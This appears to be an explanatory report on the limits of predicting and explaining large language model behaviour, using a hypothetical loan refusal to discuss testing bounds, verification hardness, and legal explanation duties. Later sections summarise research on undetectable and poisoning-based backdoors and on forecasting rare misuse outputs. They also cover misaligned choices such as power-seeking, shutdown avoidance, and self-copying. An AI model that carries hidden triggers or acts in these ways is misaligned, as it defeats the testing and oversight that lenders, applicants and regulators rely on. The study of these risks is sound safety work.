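# Predicting how large AI models behave after deployment, and what the limits mean for legal duties to explain

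## What it means to predict a model's behaviour and to explain a decision

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text and then write text of their own, one small piece at a time. Organisations use them to answer customers, summarise files and write software, and some use them to help make decisions about people. Developers and regulators want to predict how an LLM will behave in situations nobody has tried, while a person who receives an unfavourable decision wants an explanation of why it was made. Someone who understands a simpler piece of software can often both predict its behaviour and explain its decisions, but this is mostly not true of LLMs, for reasons that start with how they produce output.

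### How an LLM produces output

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The usual formula is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

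where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose only two tokens are in play, "approve" with a score of 2 and "decline" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "approve" has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it has 88%, and at 2 it has 62%. The same file, sent twice, can therefore come back with opposite recommendations. And since every token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single early draw can turn everything after it.

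The network receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. Some of these are the system prompt, the standing instructions that an organisation puts before each request. Others may come from retrieved documents, which are passages that separate software looks up and inserts. The model may also have tools. To use one, it writes a request in a set format, for example for a currency conversion, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text. Many recent models also write intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. A change to any of this text can change the output.

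Control over these things is split between the provider and the deployer. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or places it on the market, trains the network and decides which settings its customers may change. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, writes the system prompt, chooses the documents and tools, and decides what happens to the output. Providers sometimes fix settings that a deployer might want to control. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for customers of its Claude models, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if the customer sets the temperature to anything but its default. Customers can still choose among five levels of effort, supply tools and instructions, and cap the length of the output. They receive no text of the model's reasoning by default, but can request a summary. A request that leaves the reasoning setting blank ran without reasoning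 on Claude Opus 4.8 but runs with it on Claude Opus 5, so a deployer can change the procedure by changing only the model's name.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a lender receives an application for a loan of 12,000 euros. It sends the applicant's covering letter and bank statements for the past year to an LLM that it rents from a provider. In the system prompt, the lender asks for a written recommendation that ends with a score from 0 to 100, and its own software refuses every application that scores below 60. The applicant is self-employed, and the letter explains two months of low income. The LLM produces a one-page recommendation that mentions irregular income and ends with a score of 57. The software sends a refusal that no employee has read, and the applicant asks why the loan was refused. The refusal is an example of automated decision-making, which means making a decision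 about a person by technical means without meaningful human involvement.

The threshold rule is trivial to predict and to explain. Nearly all the difficulty is in predicting and explaining the 57, which came from a long series of random draws and might have been 61 on another run.

### What one can try to predict

Averages are the easiest thing to predict about a model. The standard average in training is the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next, over a large body of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so a developer can estimate it before paying for the training. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this regularity with abrupt changes in particular skills. Versions of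 GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80% right. The paper compares this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

One of their experiments resembles the loan case. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend, a task nobody had designed the models to do. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score built for the purpose. The model's false-alarm rate was 1.5 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones when the description left out race, and 2.21 times as high when it included race; for COMPAS the ratio was 1.92. Ganguli and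 colleagues warn that data of this kind contain measurement errors, so the figures are weak evidence about real courts, but they are decent evidence that a general model can acquire an ability to score people, bias included, without anyone having looked for it.

A lender probably cares less about the average than about how often one particular thing goes wrong across all the applications it will process. Two quantities determine that rate. One is the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a fixed input x makes the model show the behaviour when its output is sampled. The other is the deployment distribution D, the mix of inputs that arrives in real use. The rate is the average of the first over the second:

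rate = Σ_x D(x) · p(x)

Suppose the invented lender handles 40,000 applications a year and the model misreads a loan repayment as a gambling debt in one file out of 2,000. This changes average accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, but puts a false gambling debt in 20 people's assessments each year. Testers can estimate p(x) for the inputs they have, but they rarely know D. Chan points out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that real conditions vary too much to test exhaustively.

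A model's output on a single input is the hardest thing to predict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that we can't use this score to make an informed estimate of how the model will do on any single problem, even if we know that one problem is very easy and another very hard.

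*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds a framework around the same gap. Its illustration is six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog. Two depend on both conditions together, and the last two show no simple pattern at all. A passenger can plan around a car that fails only in fog. The framework calls the outcome of interest *validity*, meaning any measurable indicator such as correctness or safety, and defines the unpredictability of a system as the error that remains after the best available forecaster has done its work:

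Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the input, s is the system and u is the user. V is the validity in question, and v is its observed value. F_b is the set of forecasters that a budget b of data and computing power allows, and S is a penalty for forecast error. For yes-or-no outcomes, S can be the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

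Under this definition, unpredictability depends on effort, because a forecaster with a bigger budget may find a pattern that one with a smaller budget missed. But no budget can remove the unpredictability that comes from randomness. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The same is true for the applicant if the model scores this exact file 60 or above in seven runs out of ten. Even someone who knew everything about the model except the random draws could do no better.

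Forecasts also differ in who makes them: a person, the system itself through its stated confidence, or a separate model that has learned from past successes and failures. People seem to be poor at it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which they only marginally beat chance at guessing whether GPT-4 would answer correctly. Predictability alone is not the goal, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, but a good separate forecaster can make a less accurate system the better choice. In one example from the paper, one system answers 66% of questions correctly and its forecaster has a Brier score of 0.132 (lower is better), while another answers only 50% correctly but its forecaster scores 0.029. If the user can withhold questions that look likely to fail, the second system can safely answer more of them.

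This framework is harder to apply to the loan than to arithmetic, because validity needs an answer to check against and a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The lender also cannot treat the score itself as a probability. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that the probabilities LLMs give for individual cases are typically poorly calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance do not happen about 80% of the time. In many tasks, more extreme scores were still more accurate, which is a reason to send middling scores to a human. The lender's rule instead treats a score of 57 the same as a score of 5. Performance also varied widely between tasks built on the same data, so the lender would have to check performance on its own task rather than rely on a good result for another question about bank customers.

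### What one can try to explain

The applicant's "why" can be a request for quite different things.

A general explanation, given to everyone, describes how the procedure works. The lender can easily explain that an LLM reads the statements and the letter and produces a score under these instructions, that a score below 60 means refusal, and that no employee looks at the result. A specific explanation describes how the decision about this person came about, for instance that the two thin months lowered the score and the letter did little to offset them. A more basic question is which computation inside the network caused the score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, try to answer it. An answer might be a set of internal signals that respond to irregular deposits and whose removal would change the score.

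Legal writers make this distinction mainly by timing. Sovrano (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, separates the information about a system's logic that European data-protection law requires before a decision from the explanation of the decision afterwards. What the law requires of each is disputed, and the wording varies. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes a duty under the newer EU AI Act to explain "the main elements of the decision taken". *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes that computer scientists use "explainability" for the internal logic that links observations to outcomes, while lawyers use it for a person's right to learn that an algorithm is involved, or why it issued a specific decision. An engineer and a lawyer who agree that the loan system must be explainable can therefore mean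 different things.

These distinctions mattered less in an older kind of credit scoring. A simple scorecard, for example, adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Its formula is the general explanation. Applying the formula to an applicant's figures gives the specific explanation, and that calculation is also the whole of the internal computation. Applying it to next year's figures gives a prediction. A lender that uses an LLM can describe its procedure completely and still be unable to say what score a given file will get, or why it got the one it did.

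### Why success at one does not bring the other

A prediction uses conditions that someone can specify now to say what will happen later. Specific and mechanistic explanations start from an outcome and work back to its causes. A general explanation describes a procedure without forecasting any outcome, even when the lender gives it in advance.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of explanation without prediction: a classifier that assigns every case the same label. It is very easy to explain, but predicting where it will be wrong requires knowing the right label for each case, which is the problem the classifier was meant to solve. Prediction is also possible without explanation. A forecaster trained on thousands of past results may flag a file as risky without any information about the network's internals, and the applicant would learn very little from the flag.

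Sampling is another reason that explaining one output is not enough to predict the next. A perfect account of how this run arrived at 57 would include the random draws, and those will be different next time. An explanation may also be untrue. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that LLMs can imitate the explanations people give without supplying the real ones. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, and an explanation that lacks it can still completely satisfy the applicant.

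Zhou and colleagues aim to predict and explain a model's behaviour with one method. They rate each task by how much it demands of various abilities, rate each model by how much of each ability it has, and compare the two. A model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task requires 4 on the second ability and the model has 2. This mismatch both predicts the failure and explains it. However, it explains why a model fails a kind of task, and the applicant could not learn from it which entries in the bank statements mattered.

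Whether prediction or explanation matters more depends on who is asking. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and treats whether anyone could have anticipated the failure as more important than explaining it afterwards. That ranking makes sense for whoever decides whether to deploy the robot. For the applicant, who has already been refused, the explanation matters more.

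### The kinds of evidence

Research on these problems comes from several fields with different standards of proof. A statute can establish what the lender must tell the applicant, but not whether any method can produce that information. Even if a laboratory experiment shows that a method works on one model, a loan officer may not be able to use it. Each kind of evidence is suited to answering different questions, which are listed below.

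| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | How much can a test of a given size reveal about rare behaviour? |
| Forecasting experiments | How close do forecasts made before release come to later behaviour? |
| Experiments that change one condition | Does the score move when only the wording of the letter changes? |
| Records from deployed systems | What has gone wrong in real use? |
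| Statutes, rulings and guidance | What must the lender tell the applicant, and what must provider and deployer foresee and document? |
| Tests of explanations built from inputs, outputs and the model's own account | Does the stated reason match what moved the score? |
| Tests of methods that read internal computation | Can researchers find the computation behind an output, and does altering it alter the output? |
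| Engineering measurement | Can the lender run the same decision again and get 57? |
| Studies with people | Do applicants and loan officers understand an explanation, and do they judge better with it? |

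## Mathematical arguments about the limits of testing

Some limits on testing follow from arithmetic or logic, so they apply to any model the lender rents, provided the loan system meets certain assumptions. A real loan system may not meet them.

### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same mix that real users send. Each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

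1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula gives the chance of at least one failure over many real uses. For a failure rate of one in a million and a million uses, that chance is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. The expected number of failures is n·p = 1, but the chance of no failures is about 37%.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the rate at which all n tests would still pass 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, there would be about 3,000 failures in a million uses, or 120 a year in the lender's 40,000 annual applications. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

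Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many random inputs testers need to see a rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on one input in 1,000, they need 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests all pass | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
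| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

The false gambling debts appear in one in 2,000 of the lender's files, so a test of 1,000 files would more likely than not find none.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3 in 1,000 would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model is below that rate also depends on what the lender had reason to believe before testing, so it need not be 95%. Running a thousand different files once each puts a bound on the average failure rate over all applications, while running one file a thousand times puts a bound only on the elicitation probability for that file. Testers can sometimes learn more from the same inputs by recording how close each came to failing, which is the idea behind extreme-value forecasting.

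### When the tests and the uses differ

All of this assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model meets in use, and that can easily stop being true without the lender noticing. Suppose the model misreads statements from one new online bank. That bank supplied one in 10,000 of the old files from which the test was drawn, but after an advertising campaign it supplies one in ten of the new ones. A test of 1,000 old files will contain none of its statements 90% of the time. The lender would then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate of a system that fails on 10% of applications.

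Better statistics can't repair this. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. These make up a fraction ε of the test distribution and a larger fraction δ of the deployment distribution. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of m random tests contains a trigger. The tester then sees the same results from both models and can only guess which one it is. It follows that for at least one of the two models, any estimate of the deployment risk has an expected error of at least

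(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m

where L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the online bank, with L = 1, this comes to about 2.3 percentage points, several times the bound that the lender reported.

Testers can also choose inputs deliberately and follow up on anything odd. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered over the inputs without any pattern. The probability that m tests find a trigger is then still at most m·ε. But "statements from one online bank" is a pattern, and a tester who thinks of it can ask for a hundred such files.

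### Rice's theorem and a finite network

A proof that a behaviour never occurs would remove the need to test a sample of inputs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a universal method for finding such proofs. It covers any property that depends on what a program does, rather than how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

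No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints "refuse". For any program P that prints nothing, we can write a new program that runs P and then prints "refuse". The new program prints "refuse" exactly when P finishes, so such a checker could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to arbitrary AI models. It concludes that developers should build the properties they want into the architecture, including a guarantee that the system halts, rather than try to prove afterwards that a model has them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes much further, arguing that no algorithm can certify that a truly general, self-modifying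 system will stay safe.

The lender's problem is much smaller because it rents one network with fixed parameters and a maximum input length, so someone could in principle test every possible input. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for a single finite system, though intractable in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test.

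A single pass through an LLM is also weaker than a general program. Most LLMs are transformers, networks that process each token by drawing on information from the others. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) concludes that transformers with limited numerical precision cannot reliably solve some standard problems, such as systems of linear equalities, when the inputs are long enough. This result applies to transformers used as yes-or-no classifiers. If a model writes programs and runs them with a tool, those programs can be arbitrary, and predicting their behavior is a finite problem only because time and memory are limited.

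### How hard verification is

Even where an answer exists, computing it may take too long. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given input violates the property, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or rule one out, in every case.

The difficulty comes from the network's ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into 0. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm can solve. With 300 units, however, there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex, which checks both cases for a unit only when it has to, on 45 networks of 300 units each from a prototype collision-avoidance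 system for unmanned aircraft. The program could ignore many units entirely. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. An NP-complete problem can therefore still be solvable in cases that matter, although these networks are tiny compared with an LLM.

Later results cover transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a text and classify it, and asks whether at least one input leads to a given output. For an idealised encoder with no limit on input length, the question is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length, or if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. In both cases it remains at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. These results apply to methods that are fully automatic,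 never wrong and never inconclusive. They don't rule out a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", which could still be useful to a lender.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) show in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that checking can be even harder. In their simplified model, each position in the text attends to exactly one other position. Checking whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. This is because a small transformer can implement a counter that runs up to 2^(2^N), so the shortest input it accepts can be extremely long. For N = 6, the counter reaches about 1.8 × 10^19. Applicants' letters are far shorter than that, and a limit on input length rules out these cases, so this result matters less for the lender than the NP-completeness that remains even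 with the limit.

The lender would also struggle to specify what it wants proved. The aircraft networks receive the distance to the other aircraft as a number, so "far enough away" is easy to write as an inequality. But it's hard to see how anyone would write "does not mistake a loan repayment for a gambling debt" as a condition on tokens. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that general-purpose AI has no specification to verify it against.

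### Behaviour that someone has hidden

Testing is even harder if the provider is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application. Changing the last digits of the requested amount might be enough.

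"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, letting anyone with a secret key change the output by slightly altering the input. No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems, of the kind that protect digital signatures, are as hard as cryptographers believe. For some specific training methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to a tester who has the training data and the complete network, but this stronger result covers much simpler models than LLMs.

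The backdoor may still be removable even if it can't be detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The method resembles an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts correctly on most inputs, and we want to compute 17 + 25. We pick a random number, such as 9, and have the program compute 17 + 9 = 26, then 25 − 9 = 16, then 26 + 16 = 42. We repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer. The program never adds 17 and 25, so an error on that input does no harm.

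The trick works because addition has a known structure. The 2024 proofs also require the true answers to follow a certain kind of pattern, such as being close to a linear function of the input. Nobody has shown that creditworthiness, as judged from a covering letter and a year of bank statements, has such a structure.

How the backdoor gets into the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. Kaneko tested two secret rules on four LLMs of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the learnable rule, the attacker's and defender's success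 rose together, and with the hard one both stayed at chance. The result helps a defender who already has examples that trigger the backdoor, but it doesn't provide a way to find the first one.

### Systems without a shortcut

Another argument is based on complexity. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn the outcome is to let the system run. The Earth's orbit is not irreducible in this sense, because astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a distant year without simulating every day in between. The online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* draws on work by the ecologist Beckage and colleagues, who argue that ecosystems are often irreducible. The essay extends the idea to advanced AI systems interacting with their environment, and concludes that detailed knowledge of a model's internals is unlikely to give reliable predictions in new conditions.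 The argument is by analogy, and the essay claims only that such AI systems are plausibly irreducible.

Irreducibility wouldn't matter much for a single loan application, because the lender can run the model on the file as often as it likes before deciding. It would matter more for an agent that works for days and changes its own surroundings, because the tester can't reproduce those surroundings in advance.

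Even then, averages may be predictable. Beckage and colleagues point out that physicists can describe the temperature and pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program: we can predict that it will win even though we can't predict its moves without running it. The lender's false gambling debts are predictable in the same way if the errors are independent and the rate stays the same. The lender can then expect an average of 20 a year, and between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years, without knowing which files will be affected.

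But this regularity depends on the cases being independent. Beckage and colleagues themselves doubt that averaging works well for most ecosystems, because local interactions matter too much. The lender's cases would stop being independent if, for instance, a large bank redesigned its statements and the model misread all of them.

### What the proofs leave open about ordinary use

A hardness theorem describes the worst network in a class, and ordinary training may never produce a network like it. Srivastava says that the bounds come from models built to be difficult and don't imply that typical models have hidden triggers. The theorem about undetectable backdoors doesn't show how many providers have planted one.

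The sampling bound, by contrast, applies to every model, so it doesn't show whether a particular model is good or bad. Two models that pass the same 1,000 tests get the same upper bound on their failure rate, 3 in 1,000, even if one never fails and the other will fail 2,000 times in the next million uses. To tell them apart, the lender needs more tests or other evidence about how each model behaves.

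## Experiments that forecast behaviour before release

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A model can pass on two loan files even though it would fail on one about once in 50 runs and on the other about once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences in probability to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. Other researchers have tried to forecast a model's average score on a task, its success on a single question, and its rate of misbehaviour in real conversations.

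### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

The method starts from each test query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the query produces the behaviour. Testers can estimate p by sampling many outputs and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can instead calculate p in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token of the sentence. This lets them measure probabilities far too small to estimate from any practical number of samples.

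Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms here are natural ones. The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to −2.22 at one in 10,000 and 0.37 at one half. The reason for this odd transformation comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the one called Gumbel. If they do, then for high scores

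log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative. This is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares, and then extend it to scores that the test was too small to contain.

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

and, because log(1/n) = −log n,

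Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper's own version of this last line has log n − b, which appears to be a sign slip. Converting the score back into a probability gives p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))), or equivalently

−log p = exp(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −log p by the same proportion.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its LLM will ever call an applicant a fraudster. In an invented test, the worst file in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Between these two, −log p falls by a third, and the forecast is that it will keep falling by a third:

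| Number of files | −log p of the worst file | p of the worst file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

An ordinary test of 1,000 files, with one output each, would almost certainly not have produced the word. These numbers also confirm the sign error. They give a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and with those values the printed formula puts the worst of the first 100 files at 0.986 instead of one in a million. The fitted line doesn't depend on that formula, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

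The formula also implies that p approaches 1 as n grows, because −log p shrinks towards 0. If the formula is right, a large enough deployment will contain a query that almost always triggers the behaviour. The method therefore can't represent a behaviour whose probability stays below, for instance, 5% on every possible input.

### How close the forecasts came

The main experiment was about misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the answer, then measured how likely four Claude models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all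 the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The first set of experiments forecast the worst query's probability of failure (p), the share of queries with p above some threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each query has its own p. A second set, described below, applied the method to misaligned actions. The table gives the average log error, where an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

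| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: p of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: p of the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above one half | 1.05 | 4.10 |

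The extreme-value method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If this covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because the 72% were each off by at most one. So the method seems to work well in most cases and fail badly in a minority. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average log error by 0.68.

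The introduction reports a higher figure for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, with 86% falling within a factor of 10. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, repeats it. The paper doesn't list 900 among its test sizes, so it's hard to tell how the 86% relates to the 72%. I think the 72% is the safer guide to performance across settings.

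Underestimating risk is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk from the worst query in 34% of cases, while the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the extreme-value method tends to overestimate the risk.

Measuring the probability of one exact sentence misses outputs that give the same instructions in different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 outputs per query and counting those that contained a key ingredient or step. The forecast's log error for the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst one in the test. When no test query had a probability above one half of producing such an output but a later query did, the forecast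 predicted this 75% of the time. But counting 100 outputs can't measure probabilities much below 1%, so these forecasts had to extrapolate much less far than those for exact sentences.

For misaligned actions, the inputs were 100,000 system prompts of the kind a deployer might write for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. The model then answered questions with two options, one of which meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies from the ground up. The second option counts as power-seeking. The average absolute error for the worst system prompt was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely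 one, which is when a forecast is most useful. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model responds to open-ended requests.

All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from one distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same generator produced both sets. The lender's new online bank would break the assumption, as would attackers who change their queries after seeing what the model refuses. The forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while large providers handle billions of queries a day. Where the assumption holds, the method predicts the rate of a behaviour across many uses, but not which of the lender's files will show it.

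### From small models to large ones

Developers also want to extrapolate from small models to a large one they haven't trained yet. This works for loss, but often not for scores on particular tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores.

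To score a multiple-choice question, the tester starts with the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. The tester converts this into a probability, then divides it by the total probability of the listed answers. Accuracy is 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result at each stage tracked the computing power used in training, across five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That fell to 40% after the division, and the step to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

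Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because a developer has to predict the probability a model gives each wrong answer as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, with the rest spread over text that isn't on the list. It scores 1 because the correct answer has the highest probability of the four. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% but one wrong answer 6%, so it scores 0 even though it is better at predicting the correct text. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score doesn't solve this, since that also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

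In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

Scores on the same task could also follow different patterns in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On one task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which training data looked better. The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho leave open whether better techniques would raise it. They advise developers to check for a trend in their own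 setting before relying on one.

Some of the irregularity may come from how researchers run the experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied loss in models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones, so a careless search can hide a real regularity. Even with thorough tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to larger models.

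These studies are about averages, the first target of prediction. They support forecasts of loss, and of task scores where someone has checked that the task follows a trend. If a provider announces that its next model has a lower loss, that's only weak evidence that the model will read bank statements better.

### Success on a single question

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics to compare the demands of a question with the abilities of a model. The rubrics rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields, and features that make the question harder for other reasons. A question about where someone will look for an object that another person has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers checked that an LLM's ratings agreed with people's, then used it to apply the rubrics to 16,108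 questions from 63 tasks.

One feature is volume. A model that gets a simple addition right 95% of the time will get all of a set of ten right only about 60% of the time, even though each addition is no harder. Another is how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. A separate rating records how easily someone could guess the answer, as in a multiple-choice test.

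To forecast a new model's results, testers first run it on the rated questions. They then train a small program, called an assessor, to predict success or failure from the ratings. For a new task, an LLM rates the questions and the assessor estimates the model's chance of success on each one. Zhou and colleagues tested this method on 15 LLMs and report that its assessors outperformed those that used the question text without ratings. The method did especially well on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the training data, where forecasters trained on past results tend to fail.

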